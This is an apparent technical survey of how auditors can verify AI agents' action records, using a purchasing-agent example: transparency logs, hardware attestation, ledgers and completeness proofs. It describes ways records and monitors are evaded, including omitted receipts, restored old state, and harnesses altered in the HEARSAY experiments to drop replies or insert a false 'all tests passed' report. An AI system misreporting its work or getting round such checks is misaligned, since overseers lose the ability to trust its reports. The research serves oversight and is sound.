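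The auditor decides how many witnesses must sign. If *k* of *n* signatures are required, any two groups of *k* witnesses have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, so the operator needs that many dishonest witnesses to get both trees countersigned. One dishonest witness is enough when three of five must sign. Requiring four of five raises that number to three, but two witnesses being offline at once would then stop all new checkpoints. These numbers assume that the witnesses are independent, so five witnesses run by one company count as one.

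Witnesses see only roots and proofs, so they can't tell whether r4 is true or whether the firm has registered two versions of it in the same honest log. Anyone can find both versions in that log, however, so the auditor should retrieve everything registered under the firm's name instead of accepting the one entry the firm points to.

### Checkpoints on a blockchain

A firm can also publish its checkpoints on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Agent Flight Recorder collects events in batches, computes a Merkle root for each batch, links the root to the previous one, and publishes the resulting 32 bytes on such a blockchain, while the firm keeps the receipts.

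Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to publish a checkpoint on a test network. Based on assumed fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, they put the cost of 1,000 checkpoints at $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Applied to a year of regular checkpoints, this gives:

| Checkpoint every | Actions open to rewriting at the Hugging Face pace | Yearly cost on Ethereum | Yearly cost on the cheaper network |
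|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | up to 24 | about $362,000 | about $121 |
| Hour | up to 147 | about $60,300 | about $20 |
| Day | up to 3,520 | about $2,500 | under $1 |

Fees fluctuate a lot, but on the cheaper network the cost is no reason to settle for a daily checkpoint.

Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain helps most in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a log or a timestamp authority, since anyone can read it. In their tests, the system exposed all ten forked histories when it published checkpoints and none when it didn't. But the test compared each forked history with the checkpoints of the original, and a real auditor has to know which checkpoints are original. Agent Flight Recorder identifies them by the address that published them, which the operator announces separately, for example in a signed document. If one address publishes two checkpoints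 for the same batch, the earlier one counts.

A firm with two blockchain addresses could publish its true history from one and a cleaned-up history from the other. The parties therefore don't need to agree on a log in advance, but the customer needs to have saved the firm's address before the dispute. If the firm deletes its receipts and nobody else has copies, the receipts can't be recovered from the blockchain, because the published root proves that a batch existed but not what was in it.

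### SCITT and the promise of a single version

The SCITT architecture, now RFC 9943, is a general design for logs of signed statements. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software suppliers in mind and allow for other uses. The company that runs the log is called a transparency service. To register r4:

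1. The firm puts r4 in a signed envelope that names the firm as issuer and the chain as subject. If r4 is confidential, the envelope can hold just its fingerprint.
2. The service checks the signature against the firm's key and applies its own registration rules, which must themselves be in the log.
3. It adds the envelope to the log.
4. It returns a signed inclusion proof. SCITT calls this a receipt, but to avoid confusion with r4 we call it a log proof.

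The example in RFC 9943 is for the last entry in a log of eight and has three fingerprints, as expected for a tree of 2³ entries.

Emirdag and Toraman both build on this architecture but disagree about what it gives the auditor. Emirdag writes that it "guarantees" that no one can show two verifiers different versions of the same chain. Toraman writes that a log proof shows only that r4 is in "the view that log served". To rule out a second view, someone has to obtain consistency proofs and monitor the log, but Toraman's draft doesn't specify who should do this or how.

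RFC 9943 offers some support for Emirdag. In it, Birkholz and colleagues require that the log have no forks and that everyone with access see the same entries in the same order. Earlier drafts were stronger. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023) required each service to guarantee the consistency of its own log, for instance by making several copies agree, whereas certificate logs rely on independent auditors for this. *SCITT Architecture* (2024) defined non-equivocation as a state in which it is "impossible" for a service to provide different views of its log.

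Even so, Toraman is right about what the auditor can conclude from a log proof. The requirement is an obligation on the service, and a dishonest service could break it by keeping two trees and issuing a valid log proof from each. Birkholz and colleagues accept that services can be compromised. They require log proofs to support inclusion but make consistency proofs optional, so a service can comply with the standard without offering the proof that would expose a second tree. The final text drops "impossible" and defines non-equivocation as all of a service's proofs coming from a single log. That definition describes an honest service but gives the auditor no way to recognise one.

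Emirdag assumes in the security section that the service is honest and independent of the operator, and concedes that the two together could fabricate, suppress or change evidence without being detected by anyone who relies only on that service. The guarantee therefore depends on the service's honesty, which an auditor might want to check.

In the purchasing case, the auditor can do much of the checking without professional monitors. The customer has a log proof for r4 from 2 March, and the auditor gets one from the firm on 20 March. Each proof leads to a signed root, and the auditor asks the service for a consistency proof between the two roots. If the service can't produce one, it has either shown two versions of its log or rewritten it. If the customer never received a log proof, the auditor needs witnesses.

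A log can also shrink for a legitimate reason. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new log proofs from there. If the service registered r4 after that point, r4 disappears from the log, and a witness cannot tell the rollback from a dishonest rewrite. The auditor must then rely on the service's explanation and any copies that others have kept.

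The firm can also present two histories without the service's help. SCITT allows many independent services and doesn't require them to agree, so the firm could register its true receipts with one and the cleaned-up set with another. The customer can prevent this by naming the service in the contract. Within one service, Toraman's registration rules don't check for two receipts in the same place in a chain, while Emirdag's custodian has to reject the second. Emirdag's draft protects the auditor better on this point, unless the firm opens a second chain under another agent's name.

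Toraman's rules are also untried. No one has published a reproducible example of registering these receipts with an outside service. The project's software leaves out information that RFC 9943 requires, so a service that follows the standard may refuse the receipts.

Finally, the firm chooses what to register. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register some statements and hold back others, and they advise verifiers to accept a statement only if it comes with a log proof from a service they trust. A customer who follows this advice can reject an unregistered receipt, but the advice doesn't help if the firm never wrote a receipt for a payment.

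## What hardware attestation adds and where it stops

An outside log makes it hard for the firm to change r4 after registering it, but the firm still decides what to write in r4. Hardware attestation limits that choice. The firm runs its recording software in an isolated area of a processor, the software creates its signing key there, and the processor signs a statement identifying the program that holds the key. Only that program can sign with the key, even though the firm owns the machine.

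Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks everything else on the machine from accessing it, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Amazon's cloud offers Nitro Enclaves for the same purpose. A TEE contains the program that writes the text as well as the signing key, whereas a hardware module that only stores keys will sign any text from a permitted sender.

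### From a program to a public key

Suppose the firm's TEE runs a gateway that takes each payment order from the agent, sends it to the bank and signs a receipt. The auditor can link a key to that gateway as follows:

1. As the processor loads the gateway, it computes a fingerprint *m* of the code, called the measurement.
2. The gateway draws a secret key inside the TEE and computes the public key *A*.
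3. The auditor sends the gateway an unpredictable number *n*, called a nonce.
4. The gateway computes *d* = H(*n*, *A*) and passes it to the processor.
5. The processor signs *m* and *d* together with its attestation key. The chip maker has certified this key, and the firm shouldn't be able to read it.
6. The auditor checks the maker's certificate and the signature, compares *m* with the fingerprint of the approved gateway, and recomputes *d*.

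The statement includes *A*, so the firm can't present it with a key of its own. It also includes *n*, which means the processor must have signed it after the auditor asked, so the firm can't reuse an old statement.

An auditor usually arrives after the payments, when the firm may already have shut the gateway down. The customer can instead send the nonce when the contract starts and keep the resulting statement for the auditor. If the gateway never lets the secret key out, that older statement still shows that every signature under *A* came from that program.

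A restart wipes the key from memory. The gateway can then generate a new key and obtain a new statement. Alternatively, it can save the key to disk beforehand, encrypted so that only a program with the same fingerprint can read it, or an outside service can hold the key and release it only to a machine whose statement passes the checks.

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the parties standard names. The firm's machine is the attester, and its signed statement is evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values (the expected fingerprints) and with endorsements, in which the chip maker vouches for the chip. The verifier then sends a result to a relying party, who decides what to do. This verifier has a narrower job than the person who checks r4. The auditor could do that job, or hire a specialist to do it and act as the relying party.

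The standard by Birkholz and colleagues allows one organisation to fill several roles, but in an audit the firm should be only the attester. If it also supplied the reference values, it could supply the fingerprint of a gateway that halves every amount, and that gateway would pass the check. The auditor should also check who issued the result, because in one of the standard's two basic layouts the attester collects the result and presents it.

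Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried out such checks with a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that keeps a record of which software a machine has started. A TPM updates a register for each piece of software by computing

new value = H(old value, measurement)

so the final value depends on every piece and on their order, as in a hash chain. Sokolov also put the fingerprint of an agent's action outcome into the signed statement, next to the nonce. This ties one action record to one state of the machine.

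| What Sokolov presented | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The expected software and a new nonce | Attested |
| A different fingerprint in the register that stands for the AI model | Contested |
| An old statement in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome with a genuine statement | Rejected |

The TPM was a software emulation, and the checking program didn't look for a manufacturer's certificate, so it reported the emulator as "Attested". A dishonest firm could have fooled this checker with an emulator of its own. Sokolov presents the experiment as a test of the protocol and makes no claim about real hardware.

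### What the firm can no longer do

A firm that administers the signer's machine can no longer copy the key, and if it installs an altered gateway, the different fingerprint reveals the change. The approved gateway has no function for signing a €900 version of r4 a month later. The firm can still sign that version with another key, but it can't get an attestation that the other key belongs to the gateway. This helps only if the customer refuses receipts from unattested keys.

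Attestation and sending payments through an outside company both prevent the firm from controlling the text of the receipt, but with a TEE no outsider has to read the customers' payments.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where the operator may be lying. An agent's developer may claim that a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's responses and tool calls, checked every answer when it did not. In this system, the processor measures a public program that contains the guardrail, and this program then loads the developer's private agent. For each response *r* to a request *x*, the hardware signs the measurement *m* together with the hash H(*x*, *r*). Users can then check that the guardrail ran without seeing how the agent works.

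Jin and colleagues ran this on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, one byte of the statement in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This shows the software implements the checks correctly, but the trials don't cover the case of a developer who leaves the proof alone and deceives the guardrail.

The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run inside a TEE than outside one. Producing a hardware statement took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour (about $1,680 a year), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $91 a year) for a small ordinary one. Much of the price difference is for memory, because the enclave's whole system has to fit in memory. The added time and cost would not be a problem for a purchasing agent that makes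 a few payments a day, and a gateway with its own attested key needs a hardware statement only once per key, not once per payment.

### What a TRACE record contains

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes the format that the Linux Foundation now governs. A record combines a hardware statement with details of the agent's session:

| Field | Content | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| `runtime` | Type of chip and measurement | Which gateway ran |
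| `policy` | Fingerprint of the rules, and whether the gateway enforced them | Whether the €1,000 limit applied |
| `tool_transcript` | Fingerprint of the list of tool calls, and their number | How many calls the gateway handled |
| `model` | Provider, name, version and fingerprint of the weights (the model's learned numbers) | Which model the record names |
| `build_provenance` | Who built the software | Where the program file came from |
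| `appraisal` | The verifier's result and name | Who checked the hardware statement |
| `transparency` | Address of an entry in a public log | Where to look the record up |
| `cnf` | Public key | Checking the record's signature |

The project's own gateway, described in AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), measures its code, rules and configuration before it accepts any calls. It then allows, denies or redacts each tool call and by default signs one record per session. The record lists the tool, data class and decision for each call, but not payment amounts.

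The auditor may not need to know the amount. If the measured rules forbid payments over €1,000 and the gateway enforces them, "allow" means the order the gateway saw was within the limit. The gateway would have blocked r4, the €9,000 payment. In "advisory" mode it would have logged a denial but let the payment through, and in "silent" mode it would have let it through without logging anything. The gateway enforces the rules by default, but the auditor should check the mode field before relying on an "allow".

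The model field deserves less confidence. AgenTrust doesn't list the model among the things cMCP measures, and a chip in the firm's server can't measure a model that runs at another company. Sokolov notes that attesting a model version requires measuring the model itself, which not every deployment does.

The hardware behind a record also varies. cMCP has a software mode for trial use that signs records without any hardware proof. If no hardware is specified, cMCP looks first for a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud, then for a TPM, and then for AMD's or Intel's TEEs directly. AgenTrust rates the TPM's assurance as medium and the two TEEs' as high. A TPM records which software started, but by itself it doesn't hide a running program's memory from an administrator. An auditor also can't assume that an "attested" record has hardware evidence behind it, because *An Architecture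 for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses "attestation" for everything from a program's ordinary signature to hardware evidence.

Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of OPAQUE, which developed TRACE, told Infosecurity Magazine that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The current software supports a smaller claim, as Siddique (2026), who is promoting cMCP, acknowledges in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*. A record covers only which tools the agent called through the gateway, how the rules decided each call, and which rules the gateway had loaded. cMCP is still in preview, and by July 2026 its developers had tested the checking software on genuine statements from one AMD and one Intel machine, but had not done the same for TPMs.

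### A fingerprint doesn't vouch for the code

The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program works properly. A gateway with a bug that halves every amount also has a fingerprint, so somebody still has to check the program.

The content-safety guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A user could therefore get a valid proof with a harmful response. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. In their experiments the guardrail called its AI model through an outside service, so the hardware attestation covered the code that made the call but not the model that answered. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the proof as proof of safety.

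To know what *m* stands for, the auditor needs the gateway's source code and a way to derive *m* from it. A reproducible build provides this, because the same source then produces an identical program file on any computer. Jin and colleagues have users compute a value themselves and compare it with *m*, but expect most casual users to trust the community's opinion of a guardrail. TRACE records include a statement from the service that built the software. An auditor who relies on that statement instead of rebuilding the program also trusts the build service.

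An auditor has to repeat this work with every update. A firm that updates its gateway monthly has twelve fingerprints a year, and an auditor who has inspected only the January version knows little about the March version.

The measurement also has to cover anything that can change the gateway's behaviour. If the bank's address were in an unmeasured settings file, the firm could connect the approved gateway to a dummy bank and collect genuine receipts for payments that never happened. Measuring the address prevents this, because the firm then has to pay somebody €900 to get a receipt for €900. Jin and colleagues face a similar problem with the private agent, which their program loads after the measurement. An agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so they suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer.

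Finally, the processor computes *m* when it loads the program. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running gateway can change what it does without changing *m*. By default, cMCP treats a statement as fresh for 24 hours, but even a minute-old statement wouldn't reveal this kind of intrusion.

### What the gateway can't see

The gateway can record only what reaches it, and the firm controls most of the connections. The bank's reply is the easiest input to protect. The gateway can open an encrypted connection to the bank and check the bank's certificate inside the TEE, so the firm can relay the traffic but can't forge a reply. The receipt can then include the bank's actual reply, although cMCP doesn't yet extend attestation to the tool's own server. Jin and colleagues propose the same protection for the outside services their agent calls.

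Other inputs are harder:

- **The time.** Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no clock of their own and can't trust the one outside. The firm could therefore set the time that the gateway writes in r4, unless an outside party supplies it.
- **The approval.** As with an outside observer, the finance director's approval rests on the firm's word unless the gateway checks a signature from the director's own device.
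- **The customer.** The firm could tell the gateway that the €9,000 payment was for a different customer. The amount and payee in r4 would be right, but the auditor, who asked for one customer's payments, might never see it.

Payments can also bypass the gateway, as they can bypass any other observer. Keeping the bank login only inside the TEE stops the agent from making such payments, but the firm owns the account and can ask the bank for a second login.

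### Restarting from an old copy

To continue a chain after a restart, the gateway has to store the latest receipt's fingerprint somewhere, usually on the firm's disk. It can encrypt this file so that only the same program can read it. But the firm can keep an old copy, and the gateway may not be able to tell that the copy is old:

1. After r3, the firm copies the encrypted file.
2. At 14:05 the gateway sends €9,000 to the bank and signs r4.
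3. The firm stops the gateway, puts the old file back and starts it again.
4. The gateway treats the next payment as the fourth and links its receipt to r3.

The firm hands over four receipts, all with genuine signatures from the approved program. A new nonce doesn't expose the trick, because the firm is running that program. Nonces protect against old statements, the case Sokolov tested, but not against old data.

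One remedy is a hardware counter that can only go up. The gateway increases it with each receipt and won't start from a file with a lower number. The other is to store a checkpoint outside the firm after each receipt, so that r4's existence is on record before the firm can restart the gateway. If the gateway instead generates a new key at every start, the firm can't get two different fourth receipts under one key, but each start produces a separate chain, and the firm could withhold one.

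Kuehlewind and Birkholz use attestation to check whether a record is authentic and public logs to check whether it existed as claimed, and they let auditors require either or both. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' conversations, is intended to use both. The log, rather than attestation, protects against a firm that restarts its own gateway.

### The chip maker and the machine's owner

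The auditor now has to trust the chip maker or, for Nitro Enclaves, Amazon. That is an improvement, since neither has a stake in r4. But a maker that certified a false attestation key, or a thief who got into the factory's key system, could make any program look like the approved gateway. As Siddique says, such evidence narrows the set of parties the auditor has to trust but doesn't remove the need to trust someone.

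The machine's owner is hard to guard against. Birkholz and colleagues say that the owner often must not be able to extract keys, but that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible. People may therefore trust devices on their own premises and distrust those belonging to others, they note. In an audit, the purchasing firm's server is in the worst place, on the premises of the party whose honesty is in question. Siddique states that the guarantee assumes a remote attacker or a dishonest administrator, not someone with physical possession of the machine.

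In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from fully patched server processors that use AMD's and Intel's current TEEs. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Siddique still listed physical possession as a limit in July 2026.

A firm with an extracted attestation key could certify any signing key as the gateway's, and all the auditor's checks would pass. If the customer obtained the gateway's public key at the start of the contract, the firm couldn't quietly substitute a different one later. It could still forge receipts if it had also extracted the gateway's secret key.

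Before relying on a statement, an auditor should ask where the machine is. If the firm rents it in a large cloud provider's data centre, the firm's staff can't easily get at the hardware, and the provider's staff, who can, have little reason to falsify one customer's payments. A Nitro statement traces back to Amazon's certificate, so it also shows that the machine was Amazon's. An AMD or Intel certificate alone shows that the chip is genuine but not where it is, so the auditor needs the provider to confirm the location. If the server is in the firm's own office, attestation protects well against employees who have only remote access but much less well against management, so the auditor shouldn't treat it as proof that r4 is genuine.

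### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Mathematics can replace the trusted chip for one part of the problem, which is showing that a certain model produced a certain output. The firm first publishes a fingerprint *c* of the model's weights *w*. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves that it knows weights for which

H(*w*) = *c*  and  *f*(*w*, *x*) = *y*

where *f* is the calculation the model performs, called inference. Software turns that calculation into a very large system of equations, and the proof shows that the firm has numbers that satisfy all of them. The proof is zero-knowledge, which means that it doesn't reveal the weights. An auditor who checks it needs no certificate from a chip maker, and owning the machine gives the firm no advantage.

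Proving how a model produced an answer takes a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover every multiplication involved, and there can be billions or more. Jin and colleagues call such proofs prohibitive and treat TEEs as the efficient alternative.

Even if the proof took little compute, the firm would still control the input. The firm could run the same model on an invented invoice and prove, correctly, that the model proposed a payment of €900. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random numbers are also an input, and the firm could try many until it got an answer it liked. The proof also ends at the model's output, so it can't show what the harness sent to the bank. If the firm's agent uses a model that another company runs, only that company has the weights needed to make the proof.

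## Missing and invented actions in signed records

The firm can hide the €9,000 payment without deleting or altering anything if the harness sends the order to the bank and writes no receipt. The receipt for the fifth payment then links directly to r3. Every signature is valid, and any checkpoint held outside the firm matches the receipts, because the missing payment never had one.

Such a record has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its entries since the harness sealed them, but it lacks completeness, which would require an entry for every action of the stated kind. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, since their recorder protects the events it receives but can't ensure that every event reaches it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the protection of agents' records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the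 approaches it surveys have any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, and even the highest level covers only integrity.

A record can also contain too much, since the firm can sign a receipt for an action that never took place.

### Two days with the same records

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who reads only the firm's own records can never confirm a claim about all of the agent's payments. Because the proof needs an exact claim, they call a claim auditable only if its maker has specified in advance the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. The purchasing firm could instead claim that every payment the agent made with the customer's money on 2 March was within the €1,000 limit.

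The verdict is SUPPORTED if the evidence shows that the records captured every payment and that every payment was within the limit, CONTRADICTED if the records establish a breach, and UNDECIDABLE otherwise. If the verdict is UNDECIDABLE, the auditor also names the missing record.

The proof rests on a simplified model of the parties:

1. The audited party, here the firm and its agent, writes its own records and may sign them.
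2. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it didn't take.
3. An independent writer, such as the bank, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
4. If an independent writer records an approval under someone's account, that person gave it.

A "world" is one full history of the day, including the records, that fits these assumptions. Two worlds are enough for the purchasing case:

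| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent made | Four, each within the limit | The same four, and one of €9,000 |
| Receipts the harness signed | Four | The same four |
| Signatures and links | Valid | Valid |
| Count in the outside checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| The firm's claim | True | False |

A decision rule takes the records and returns a verdict. The rule is sound if it returns SUPPORTED only when the claim is true and CONTRADICTED only when it is false. Write *E*(*w*) for the records that the rule *d* reads in world *w*. Because *E*(*w*₁) = *E*(*w*₂), the rule has to give the same verdict in both worlds:

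*d*(*E*(*w*₁)) = *d*(*E*(*w*₂))

A sound rule must return UNDECIDABLE in both worlds, because SUPPORTED would be wrong in World 2 and CONTRADICTED would be wrong in World 1. Zhao and colleagues call this the same-records lemma.

The coverage corollary extends the lemma to every possible day. If one could add a forbidden payment to any world without changing the independent records that the rule uses, then a sound rule never returns SUPPORTED. If the claim is already false, SUPPORTED is wrong. If the claim is true, adding a €9,000 payment that the firm leaves out makes it false while the records stay the same, so the lemma applies. An auditor is always in this position when they have only the firm's records, or when their independent record covers the wrong thing, such as a mail provider's log when the claim is about payments.

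Under the integrity corollary, signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the firm's entries cannot reveal an omitted payment, because the omission changes none of them. Likewise, if only the firm's records show that the finance director approved a payment, those records could be identical even if the director never approved it.

None of this shows that the firm is guilty. An auditor may well think World 1 more likely, perhaps because the firm has been reliable for years. But the four receipts can't be the reason, since both worlds contain them. Zhao and colleagues leave out judgements of likelihood, sampling, and the question of how large an error matters, all of which are part of a professional audit. Their proof is useful in practice because it shows that the auditor needs a record outside the firm's control that would look different if the agent had made a forbidden payment.

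### Why one payment can refute the claim

A single authenticated record of a breach is still enough to contradict the claim, because the breach makes the claim false no matter what else happened. A breach is harder to prove when it consists of someone failing to act. To show that nobody approved a payment, the auditor needs a complete approval log for the period in which someone could have approved it.

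The auditor also has to show that the agent made the payment. In one part of the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is UNDECIDABLE until another record identifies the sender, such as the gateway's note of which program connected. A fifth payment on a bank statement would raise the same doubt if the firm's clerks shared the agent's login.

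The assumption that the firm never invents an action is unrealistic, since a key holder can sign anything. The assumption matters mainly for results about contradiction. Under the model, r4 by itself proves that the firm made a payment of €9,000. Without the assumption, r4 is only strong evidence, and the auditor should check with the bank. The results about support still hold without the assumption, because allowing inventions only adds worlds that the auditor has to rule out.

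### What existing frameworks record

The proof shows what could be hidden in a record, but not how often this happens in practice. In *HEARSAY*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses that people use, most of them for coding agents. They first searched the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None keeps one. Thirteen have nothing similar, and the other three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes. One of those three also computes a checksum over its log.

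A language model inspected the frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed. People rechecked some of the first model's findings on other properties, but not on this one. The sample includes no closed products, such as Claude Code, and no dedicated receipt tools, so the result describes open-source frameworks as their developers publish them.

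Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one harness, the coding assistant aider, and made it falsify its record while running. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This is expected, because the harness computed the fingerprints from the false text. The test is best read as a demonstration, and it doesn't estimate how often harnesses falsify records.

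A record can also lose content when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent unmodified with GPT-5.5 as the model. In 19 of 28 runs, the record lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. Of 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because they came in groups and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept, and the other two are unexplained.

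Nearly all of these calls were refused, so the records mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. Those omissions could still matter to an auditor. If a purchasing agent requested payments of €9,000 and €900 in one reply, then requested only the €900 after a refusal, a harness like this would leave no record of the larger request.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. SWE-agent produced 4 misleading records in 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 12 in 28 with DeepSeek V4.

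### What readers notice

An auditor might hope to recognise a false record by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues tested this on records from 140 runs, in which five harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice. They took 115 of the records and made one change in a copy of each, removing an entry in 46, changing one in 28 and adding a false one in 41. They refined the changes until a model that saw the original and the copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. (Another company's model managed 61%, which is.)

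Three models and twenty people then judged the records without seeing the two versions together. The table shows the majority of three verdicts for the human judges.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Removed entries noticed | Changed entries noticed | Invented entries noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
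| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with a removed entry and 20% of the unaltered ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Such error rates would be a serious problem in an audit where few records are altered. If 10 of 1,000 records were altered, Sonnet would flag about 5 of the 10 along with 52 unaltered ones, and Gemini would flag about 9 along with 413 unaltered ones.

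Missing entries are harder to notice than invented ones because they leave nothing suspicious to read. Dai and colleagues also showed Sonnet and DeepSeek the 28 records that aider had falsified and 14 honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account:

| Record | Sonnet answered "unfaithful" | DeepSeek answered "unfaithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 (one answer was unreadable) | 11 of 14 |
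| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False sentence added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Sonnet's perfect score on the added sentence depended on what Dai and colleagues asked. When they asked only what had happened in those runs, Sonnet quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

The records were still useful for understanding the work. With a record, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. Sonnet classed 87% of the passages it cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but only 69% did. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the lower figures are generous, because they include tool output that the harness had filed itself. An auditor who asks a model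 to summarise the firm's receipts should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of how well supported the summary is.

### A ledger kept outside the harness

The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose is a second account of the run that the harness doesn't write. A harness has to call the model and has to act on its surroundings, so they recorded both:

1. All traffic between harness and model goes through a proxy, which logs each request and reply.
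2. A separate recorder logs each program the harness starts and each file it changes.
3. Both write to a ledger that the harness can't edit. The ledger is a hash chain, and a public service timestamps its latest row.
4. After the run, software splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of the agent's text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output.
5. The software compares these units with the ledger in both directions.

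If *L* is the set of units in the ledger and *R* the set in the harness's record, the comparison gives

missing = *L* ∖ *R*,  invented = *R* ∖ *L*

where the first expression means everything in *L* that isn't in *R*. A changed entry shows up as invented, because its new text isn't in the ledger. No reader has to judge whether the record sounds plausible.

The comparison needs some exceptions, since a harness legitimately writes text that never passes through the proxy. For example, the output of the last command in a run doesn't go back to the model. Without an exemption for it, the software reports an honest entry as invented. Dai and colleagues tested the method on three sets of records that matter most for an audit:

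| Records | Falsifications reported | Honest records flagged as containing invented or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| aider, falsified while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4, whose records the developers of the rules hadn't used | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

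The 109 consist of 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of 43 inventions. The false alarms are the weaker result in that row. An auditor using only the exemptions named in advance would have wrongly flagged 32% of the honest records, most of them because of the last-output problem. Dai and colleagues reduced this to one record after seeing what caused the alarms, so the lower figure doesn't predict how the method will perform on new records.

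The GPT-5.5 runs are the better test because Dai and colleagues had committed to every rule and exemption before the records existed. The software raised no false alarms in the 84 records, but that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, and the runs share the same fourteen tasks. It correctly reported missing entries in 15 of the records, where SWE-agent had dropped calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared 199 honest records with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged every one.

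They later repeated the test with the two remaining harnesses under the same rules. The software reported 52 of 56 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 56 honest records. The count of 52 reflects a correction to the scoring, because the planned script misread one harness's database. They also gave a model the checking rules and asked it to get false entries past them. It found one gap, which they closed.

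Exemptions can let alterations go undetected. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed a final test output from failed to passed, and the rules exempt final outputs. In the purchasing case, an altered bank reply to the last payment of a run could be missed for the same reason.

The proxy alone would also miss a harness that gives the same false result to the model and the record. Dai and colleagues built one that changed failed tests into passed ones before either received the result, so the model traffic matched the record. The recorder on the other side had logged the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs without altered results. A purchasing harness could similarly send both the model and the record a false report that the bank had declined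 a payment, which only the traffic with the bank would disprove.

The proxy added about a millisecond per call. The ledger took 2.78 times as much storage as the records, although Dai and colleagues calculate that 1.08 times would be enough. These results come from one operator and programming tasks of at most seven minutes. The study involved no payments, and a version that covered them would have to log traffic with the bank instead of programs and files.

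### When the firm also runs the ledger

Dai and colleagues assume that the harness may lie but the operator is honest. The purchasing firm controls both, so their ledger can't settle the auditor's doubts about the firm. In their set-up, the harness's database account can only add rows, but the database's owner can switch off that protection and delete rows. They concede that, without a copy outside the operator's control, the ledger is only a consistency check that the operator runs on itself.

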